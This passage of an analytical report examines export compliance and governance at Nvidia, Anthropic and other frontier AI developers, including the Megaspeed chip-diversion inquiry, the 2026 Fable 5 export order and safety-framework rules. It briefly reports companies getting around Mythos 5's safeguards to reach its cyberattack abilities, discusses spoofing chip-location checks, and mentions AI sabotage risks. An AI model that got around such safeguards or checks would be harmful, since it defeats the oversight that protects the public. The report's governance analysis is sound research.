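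The November 2025 imports came after both dates. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), a partisan website's digest of reports by Semafor, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal, puts their value at about $787 million, or about $45,000 per processor. Bloomberg's review of trade records found that Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment in all, about six times that amount.

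Teter's interview suggests a possible explanation. According to the House summary, he indicated that Nvidia may not have told its server makers about the block. If so, Nvidia's sales staff would have stopped dealing with Megaspeed while companies that had already bought the processors continued to supply it. Megaspeed could also have bought from a reseller, or the goods could have been in transit when the block began. Leybold's shipping clerks could stop an order that lacked a signature because the pumps left from Leybold's own premises. Nvidia's servers leave from other companies' warehouses, so a block works only if those companies know about it.

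Bloomberg has also reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the government fell about 50,000 chips short. At the November price, those chips would be worth more than $2 billion. The gap could be innocent, since Nvidia knows its own invoices better than its server makers' deliveries. But investigators had also asked for indirect sales, and a company needs records of where its partners' products go to answer such a request.

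Even on the later date, Nvidia's block came 13 months before the government's. A company that screened its customers only against official lists would not have flagged Megaspeed until November 2026. The listing may be narrower than it looks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that the department left out a designation that extends the ban to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware points out in reply that the worldwide rule already covers advanced chips, and that listed companies' licence applications face a presumption of denial.

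### What Nvidia's inspections could show

In November 2025, five months after the June listing, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". On 29 October 2026 he said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's processors. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* presents both statements alongside his House interview, in which he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

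Huang told the senators that the June listing happened because some staff at a Megaspeed data centre did not want visiting Nvidia employees to examine the technical systems, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Two days earlier, he had told the House that he did not know the reason. The two answers may be consistent, since Huang said he had learned the circumstances only that week, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

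Inspectors can truthfully say they "found no diversion" even when staff obstructed the inspection. Sampling is a powerful test when the inspector picks the sample. If a customer has diverted 5 percent of its chips, an inspector who checks the serial numbers of 100 chips drawn at random from its purchase records has a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The check is almost worthless if the customer chooses which rooms to open. Counting chips without checking serial numbers is also weak, because a customer can show the same machines at two sites.

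Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium powder. Each chip can be identified individually, so an accountant does not have to allow for measurement error and can look for an explanation when one is missing. According to the House summary, however, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips are worth a little over $2 million and would not fill one of Nvidia's large racks, which hold 72, so they are far too few to train a leading model. But if the same tolerance applied at every site, a smuggler could take 5,000 chips by removing 50 from each of a hundred data centres.

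In the Senate, Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He blamed companies "down the road from our customers' customers' customers". He said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips but acknowledged that it might have. Dan Traficonte of Northeastern University told CBS News that he saw Huang as careful rather than disingenuous, and that a sophisticated customer could have deceived Nvidia despite its best efforts.

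American export rules do not let a seller rely on deliberate ignorance. They define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and regulators may infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of facts. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used similar language when he accused Huang of "willful blindness", but his accusation is not a legal finding.

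Nvidia emphasises that it blocked Megaspeed without a formal warning. Megaspeed was not yet on the government's blacklist, and Nvidia had not received an "is informed" letter, which the bureau sends to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Senator Scott has demanded a list of all such letters since January 2025. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Nvidia's statement and notes that investigators had asked for the sales records a month before the block. That request was already a strong hint, and it would have met the "reason to believe" standard that Leybold set for itself. Huang told senators he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", which suggests that Nvidia could have acted earlier.

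### A general counsel with three jobs

Teter joined Nvidia in 2017 after a career as a patent lawyer. He oversees its legal, lobbying and compliance work, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer faces Congress after CEO shifts scrutiny onto him*. Hindustan Times' *He Was Jensen Huang's 'Pit Bull' in D.C. Now He's Playing Defense* reports that Nvidia paid him $14.3 million in its 2026 fiscal year.

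Lawmakers say that Huang named Teter as the person responsible for export controls. Meeks told reporters that when lawmakers asked Teter, he said "it really wasn't him". Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge", according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, said in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) that Teter had made conflicting statements about who was ultimately responsible and had pointed to subordinates.

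These accounts are hostile, and they differ about how much Teter knew. Moolenaar said Teter could not give straight answers, while Mast said he "knew all the answers", even if the answers were unsatisfactory. Teter may only have meant that someone on his staff ran the programme day to day, which would be normal in a company of Nvidia's size. But an auditor would first ask who can stop a sale, and the two most senior people involved seem to have given different answers.

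Teter used that power at least once. By Huang's account, Teter put Megaspeed on the no-sell list himself, and Huang learned of it only afterwards. BNP's compliance officers never managed anything similar with a customer worth billions. But the cost to Nvidia was probably small, because demand for its chips exceeded supply in 2025 and it could sell elsewhere whatever Megaspeed did not get. Refusing a customer would be harder for a compliance office in a year when Nvidia had chips left over.

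Teter's other duties conflicted with his compliance role. Freedom Bunker relays Semafor's report of a call in January 2026 about the conditions for H200 sales to China. Officials wanted chip sellers to know who a cloud company's customers were before shipping, and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Teter reportedly called the first requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia pressed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. He also reportedly told the officials that President Trump wanted the matter to move quickly.

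According to the House summary, Teter shared the draft conditions with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position on a call with several government agencies. He did this to assist Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, and joined the call at Kessler's request. The majority described this as Chinese companies helping to write American security rules. The bureau says it routinely works with companies on licence conditions, and that four departments approve the final version.

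There is a good argument for giving both jobs to one person, because the lawyer who has to apply a rule knows which parts of it will not work, and officials need to hear that. Leybold's export office also talked to governments constantly, though mostly to ask whether it should refuse an order. The drawback is that an export officer who wanted to ask cloud companies about their customers would have had to propose this as good practice to a superior who had just told the government it would ruin the deal, and few employees would do that.

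The same combination caused trouble in the Megaspeed investigation. According to the House summary, Teter learned from an email in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang, who was then or until recently a Megaspeed executive, and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss the Singapore government's investigation of her. He understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed attorney, and shortly afterwards to Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials. When Teter asked them about the case, they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation.

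The Justice Department took control of the case soon afterwards, and some officials there feared the contact had tainted it, according to Freedom Bunker, citing The Wall Street Journal. The Commerce Department says Kessler never ordered anyone to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia says it wanted to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. A good compliance office would do the same with a suspicious customer. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence over the investigation, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

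Nvidia's explanation would be easier to accept if its general counsel had not also been its chief lobbyist, with regular access to the officials who write the rules. An investigator who received his call could not tell whether he was acting as a lawyer or a lobbyist. It also matters when Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed. If it stopped in June, Teter was asking about a former customer, but if it stopped in October, the company still had sales to protect.

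Jensen Huang also had a conflict of interest, because he had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Nvidia says that Teter did not know about the relationship when he contacted Kessler. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House summary. Teter also believes that Jensen Huang withheld information from him. Compliance staff routinely ask salespeople about their ties to a buyer, but a general counsel who reports to the chief executive can't easily ask him about his.

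### The changes of November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. On 17 November the board announced a committee to oversee national security policy and export compliance. According to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*, the board also said that day that it did not intend to bring him back. It reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump intervened, while an independent panel was still investigating reports that foreign intelligence had targeted him.

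On 30 November Nvidia announced three new posts: chief compliance officer, chief security officer, and vice president of global intelligence and national security. All three report to Huang. The compliance officer also reports to the board, although under an earlier plan the post would have reported through a committee. Nvidia did not explain why all three report to Huang, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*.

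Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, told Reuters that reporting to both the chief executive and the board was perfectly normal. He thought the important question was which of them could hire and dismiss the officer and set her pay. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, called the post "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive" and suspected that it might give Huang more freedom by creating the appearance of oversight. Nvidia said in its statement that it was expanding its compliance programmes and safeguards and working with Congress and the administration. Huang told senators that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully", according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

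Busenbark's prediction was premature because Nvidia had not yet hired anyone, but the board had reason to be wary of opposing Huang. Nvidia's shares fell sharply after he left and rose more than 30 percent on the day he came back. Parella found that investors often push companies to follow international rules, but here they rewarded the return of a chief executive whose conduct was still under investigation. A compliance officer who reported him to the board would be asking the directors to risk another fall in the share price. Reporting him would also be harder because Stephen Neal, the lead independent director, worked with Teter for years at the law firm Cooley.

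Nvidia also made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips. The software verifies where each chip is and that it is genuine, so that export officials can audit the records. In 2025, according to Semafor, Nvidia told congressional staff that a proposed requirement to locate its chips would need entirely new technology and that the location checks would be easy to spoof.

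Software can establish a chip's location by timing signals. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply within 3 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 600 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 300 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, and relaying the message would only add delay. To defeat this check, a smuggler would need a device near Singapore that could pass as the chip, so the software must also verify a secret key that nobody can copy out of the chip.

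A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The software then stops receiving reports from it, which could equally result from a power cut or a broken machine, and an employee has to decide whether to ask about it. An employee who can ignore 50 chips missing from a site can do the same when 50 chips stop reporting.

Nvidia says the system involves more than 100,000 chips. At $45,000 each, Megaspeed's reported purchases alone would be about that many chips, so the system probably covers only a small part of what Nvidia has sold abroad. The figure should grow as the new requirement takes effect, and it is one of the few measures of Nvidia's programme that outsiders could track from year to year.

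Location checks would catch a server moved to Shenzhen, but not a Shenzhen company renting a server in Malaysia, because the chip would be where it was supposed to be. To detect the rental, Nvidia would have to ask the cloud company who its customers were, as officials proposed for the H200 sales. In 2025 that would have meant asking Megaspeed, where some staff did not want Nvidia's visitors to examine the computers.

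## Who answers for outside obligations inside frontier AI developers

Like Nvidia's cloud customers, companies that sell access to AI models over the internet have to decide whom to let in. For years American export law left that decision largely to them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A January 2025 rule would have controlled model weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training a model, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote use.

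Developers screened customers anyway. Sanctions law applies to them as it does to any American company, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer their services only in listed countries, which do not include China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms from excluded countries, wherever they operate. Like the Leybold Charter, this ownership test was a company policy stricter than export rules required. It was aimed at buyers that might use a Singapore address to hide a Chinese parent company.

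### The order that shut down Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that was available only to selected partners, for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the kind of notice Nvidia said it never received about Megaspeed. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model.

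American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". The letter therefore covered a Canadian working in Chicago, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

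A legal order therefore caused the suspension, although it did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. A developer can see a customer's billing address, payment card and internet address, which suggest where the customer is but not her citizenship. Asking customers for their citizenship would not have been enough. If a service had ten million foreign users and 99 percent of them answered honestly, the other 100,000 would still get in, and giving each of them access would be an unlicensed export. Leybold's staff could ask 26 questions about a vacuum furnace because they handled only a few thousand cases in two years.

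Anthropic and the administration disagree about what led to the order. Anthropic says that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Older and weaker models could do the same when Anthropic tested them. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the more advanced model's full cyberattack abilities. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic had refused to pull the model back and was under export controls within two hours.

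Anthropic's account is more specific, but the company was defending its product. Michael gave his account four months later, as an official whose department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. If he is right, someone at Anthropic, whom neither account names, declined an informal request and then obeyed a legal order on the same day.

On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The company said the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most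 capable models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

The letter relied partly on a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but it covered every foreign person in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies, usually about particular buyers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown says the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the order set aside.

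An exporter of pressure gauges can check her product against the Commerce Control List before she accepts an order, but the department had not published an entry for models that Anthropic's staff could consult. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could use a holding category in its regulations to publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that other developers would know whether their next model needed a licence. Until it does, export officers at those companies can only guess what would trigger a similar letter.

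In October Michael, by then a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Using them that way would blur their purpose. A compliance officer can more easily teach colleagues to respect a control on military end users than a penalty for failing to cooperate with officials.

### Who signs at Anthropic

The Commerce Department addressed its 30 June letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This is only weak evidence of who runs export compliance there. Anthropic has published much more about who decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

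Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, the company's experts write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or release models. The officer also approves relevant development and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, and receives reports of violations. The officer's listed duties do not include export control.

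If both signatures are necessary, the officer can stop a release by refusing to sign, as Herkert could stop an order at Leybold. But the policy's governance rules do not cover what happens when the two signatories disagree, or who appoints, pays and dismisses the officer. According to Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, who took over the post in October 2024, was a co-founder and the chief science officer, and his predecessor, Sam McCandlish, was a co-founder and the chief technology officer. A co-founder is harder to overrule than a compliance officer in Geneva, but he also has a larger stake in the company's success, and as head of science he would be judging his own colleagues' work.

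After the two executives approve the Risk Report, it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic needs explicit approval from both only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. Requiring extra approval here is sensible, because German exporters to Iraq also told themselves that a competitor would make the sale if they did not.

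Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and the filing describes who controls the board. A trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely.

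Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, neither of whom is a company executive, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee that nominates directors is less independent because it includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Stock exchange rules allow this because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

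About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether its decisions were right. An external review of the Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the published version omits so much that an outside expert could not assess the risk. The trust can also ask for a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic (2026) added both powers to the policy in April.

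These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there, and they can publish their criticisms. But the company can send them the report up to a week after the board receives it, and then asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have already made their decision. A reviewer can embarrass Anthropic but cannot delay a release, and unlike ZTE's monitor, she has no duty to report a violation to a regulator.

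Employees have better ways to raise concerns than BNP's compliance officers did. At least 200 of them receive the complete Risk Report. They can report a suspected violation anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer goes to at least one board member. Nobody outside the company can tell how often staff have used these channels, or whether an officer has ever refused to sign.

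Anthropic can also change the rules it checks itself against. When it reviewed the first year of the policy in 2024, it found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The change was probably an improvement, but an ink plant manager who files her thiodiglycol declaration late cannot change the deadline set under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

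### The other four developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published safety frameworks in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions are better evidence of how each company designed its process than of who signs off on decisions today.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough but has no veto. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it, which amounts to a veto if the directors learn of a problem in time.

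Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the company may release it generally only after a corporate governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council or Trust and Compliance Council, has found the safety case adequate. A committee is harder to pressure than one officer, but its members can more easily assume that somebody else has checked.

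Meta's framework, also from February 2025, left approval to senior leaders, who could ask for further tests or demand more safeguards before a release. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its "critical" risk level and the company could not reduce the danger. In August 2025, xAI planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each main danger, such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. A risk owner resembles the employee who runs Nvidia's export programme day to day, and a risk owner needs to know whether she can stop a release or only warn about it.

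In all five companies, the people who test the models mostly give advice, and executives or management committees make the decisions. This arrangement is normal and may work well when executives take the advice seriously, but BNP had the same arrangement and its executives did not take the advice seriously.

### What the rules require of a company's organisation

Several rules now apply to how these companies organise their safety work. They differ greatly in legal force.

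| Rule | What it asks of the company | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Named people to oversee, manage, monitor and audit serious risks | Voluntary to sign, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration, a safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
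| Illinois's SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of compliance | Audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention | Nothing directly | Binds only states that ratify it |

The provision that comes closest to regulating the compliance office itself is Commitment 8, in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025 for developers of general-purpose models. A company that signs must assign responsibility for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from its most capable models, at every level of the organization. A board committee or similar body oversees the work. Executives manage the risks their own departments create, and another senior executive supports and monitors them. An internal audit function, with outside help where appropriate, checks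 that the whole system works.

The monitoring executive must not also run research, product development or another core business that creates the risk. The chief science officer would therefore be a poor choice, although a company could keep him as its responsible scaling officer and name someone else for the Code. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and let employees challenge decisions without retaliation. Under Commitment 8, each company decides whether its monitor can halt a release. BNP's compliance staff lacked a comparable power.

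OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Commitment 8, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it must demonstrate its compliance to the European Commission by other means. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of these developers' worldwide annual turnover, or almost $1 billion for a company with yearly sales of $32 billion.

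California's penalty is much smaller, at no more than $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 were $16 billion, according to a headline on NDTV Profit. At that rate the company takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes. Under the deterrence formula, such a fine would not change the decision on a valuable release even if the state were certain to find out. The publicity or the prospect of stricter laws might change it.

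SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise. Anthropic, which supported the bill, said developers would have to keep the commitments in their frameworks or face penalties. It now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law, which covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, model weight protection and incident response (Anthropic). Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Separating the two is practical because the law has its own definitions, but it also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document, which a prosecutor would find harder to use.

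SB 53's whistleblower section protects a narrow but well-chosen group of employees, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They are roughly the people this report calls the compliance office. An engineer in another department who noticed the same danger would have to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law. The section is weaker than the "empowered official" rule in American arms-export law, because it protects employees who report a danger but gives nobody the right to refuse to sign.

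Researchers disagree about how well California can verify AI developers' claims under SB 53. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find no independent verification mechanism in the law, because developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments and not the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper are more convincing on the law as written. Ziosi partly concedes the point by recommending that California strengthen its means of evaluating models. Several contributors to Ziosi's report have since joined the organisations concerned, including Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

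The Illinois audits would fill part of this gap. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes them as annual and independent, and they will test compliance with the law. Such an auditor can find that a company skipped a test it had promised, but is less likely to judge whether a test was any good. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents may affect companies sooner. A developer that operates in both New York and California will probably write one procedure for the shorter deadline, much as DHL applies one screening policy everywhere.

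### Models that stay inside the company

The manager of the ink plant has to declare the thiodiglycol she consumes on site, even if none of it is sold. AI law is weaker on internal use. Developers use their best models internally to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. Kwon and Casper point out that these models often have fewer safeguards than public ones, that some are "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and that they may have permission to change the company's code or start training runs. Customers and outside researchers can't see these models, so they won't notice a problem.

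SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But Kwon and Casper note that the laws do not define key terms such as "extensively" or specify which changes to a model require a new report between summaries. An internal model can change every week. The quarterly summary is similar to the ink plant's declaration, but it has no quantities, thresholds or inspectors.

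EU law is less certain. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those developed and used only for scientific research. An internal model that also writes the company's production code should fall outside that exception, though the company's lawyers could argue about where research ends. The detailed report on a model is due when the company places the model on the market. Before then, regulators mainly have the company's general safety framework and its duty to report serious incidents. In the US, a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have allowed enforcement only after release, which is too late to oversee earlier internal use.

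Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter in one respect. If the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But Anthropic makes that decision itself, whereas American nuclear regulators have inspectors at the plant who can see the monitoring data.

The Fable 5 order reached further inside a company than any of these safety laws. For two weeks it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5, because their use counted as an export. But an export control only restricts who may use a model, so it would not have stopped American employees from using it dangerously.

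### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An article in the National Law Review describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should also test them. An independent committee of the board should receive both sets of findings and make sure managers fix the problems.

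The scheme resembles Commitment 8, and both resemble the way banks divide work among managers, risk officers and auditors. The accord covers training, so it extends to models that a company never sells, which the laws handle badly. Meta rejected the EU's Code but accepted a similar structure here, perhaps because breaking the accord has fewer consequences. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

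The accord leaves out what a compliance officer would most need to know. It does not define an independent auditor, set standards for the tests, or require companies to publish the results. The board committee must see that managers deal with problems, but it does not have to delay a release while they do. An auditor hired and paid by the company may still do honest work, but the accord gives her none of the protections that ZTE's monitor had. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", and any such law would need to add those protections.

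### The one treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty among these rules, so only it could create an international obligation in the strict sense. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024, but a signature alone does not bind a state to carry out the treaty's terms. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and none had by the middle of 2025.

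The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful a model may be. States that join must apply its principles to their own public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, states must address the risks but can choose between applying the convention's duties directly and taking "other appropriate measures". States must also have rules for identifying, documenting and reducing risks, and must consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

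The convention would therefore affect a company only through its own state's law. An EU government could cite the AI Act, and an American one might argue that existing statutes and voluntary commitments were enough. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call this a shallow treaty, since a state could join and change very little.

The AI convention also exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it in the laboratory could therefore argue that the convention did not yet apply. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, inspectors can visit a plant because of what it makes and uses, whether or not it has customers.

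## Frontier AI developers' own rules under commercial pressure in 2026

No treaty limits AI training, so the developers' own safety frameworks were the closest thing to such a limit that company staff had to uphold in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both had to interpret their frameworks that year while valuable models were waiting for release. Both companies published some of their reasons, but no prosecutor has published their internal emails, as the Justice Department did with BNP Paribas. It is therefore easier to learn what executives decided than who objected.

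### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy turned the pledge into if-then rules. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company had to introduce stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model. Taken literally, the policy required Anthropic to stop developing its main product whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

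In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a strong case that its newest model was below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic described their cost as reasonable. The next steps would have cost much more, because they involved protecting models from government-backed hackers. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that nobody could yet meet the most demanding security standard of this kind.

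Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge. It separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic made the change mainly because of competition, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

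Anthropic also said the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. It supported a laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The accountants at Tokai had a similar problem with plutonium, since nobody can enforce a limit when the measurement error is larger than the quantity that matters.

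Anthropic did retain two narrower promises to delay a "highly capable" model, for instance one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Under the first, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Under the second, it will delay if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. A treaty that visibly bound every developer might trigger the second promise.

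Under the new policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME article, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously. Jared Kaplan defended the change to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If Kaplan was still the Responsible Scaling Officer, he was in charge of carrying out the pledge and was also one of the two people who proposed dropping it.

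At BNP, executives overruled compliance staff who wanted a stricter interpretation of the rules, whereas at Anthropic the people who worked on the safety policy wanted the looser version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of GovAI, which studies AI governance, includes one of their arguments. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so staff had an incentive to conclude that it had not. An ink maker would have the same incentive if reporting more than 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol meant closing the plant. The usual remedy is to have an outsider do the measuring, but Anthropic's policy seldom requires this.

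Anthropic attributed the change in its safety policy to competition. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* called the company's reasoning "spurious" and pointed out that Trump officials were then threatening a $200 million Pentagon contract. Competition is a better explanation than the contract, because the officials objected to Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are separate from the safety policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, also says he had been pushing for it for about a year.

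Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They argue that a pause would have been a convincing signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, while a report in which the company says the risk is too high and then justifies a release would attract less attention. They also feared that other developers would copy the weaker commitment without the accompanying reporting. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. A footnote in the 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its safeguards in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever another developer was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund concluded that it is better for a company to admit a constraint than to retain a promise it would break.

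That is probably true for the public, but the old pledge was more useful to an employee who wanted to object, because she could quote the company's promise to stop. Under version 3.0 she would have to argue about how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic was, and she would seldom have the evidence.

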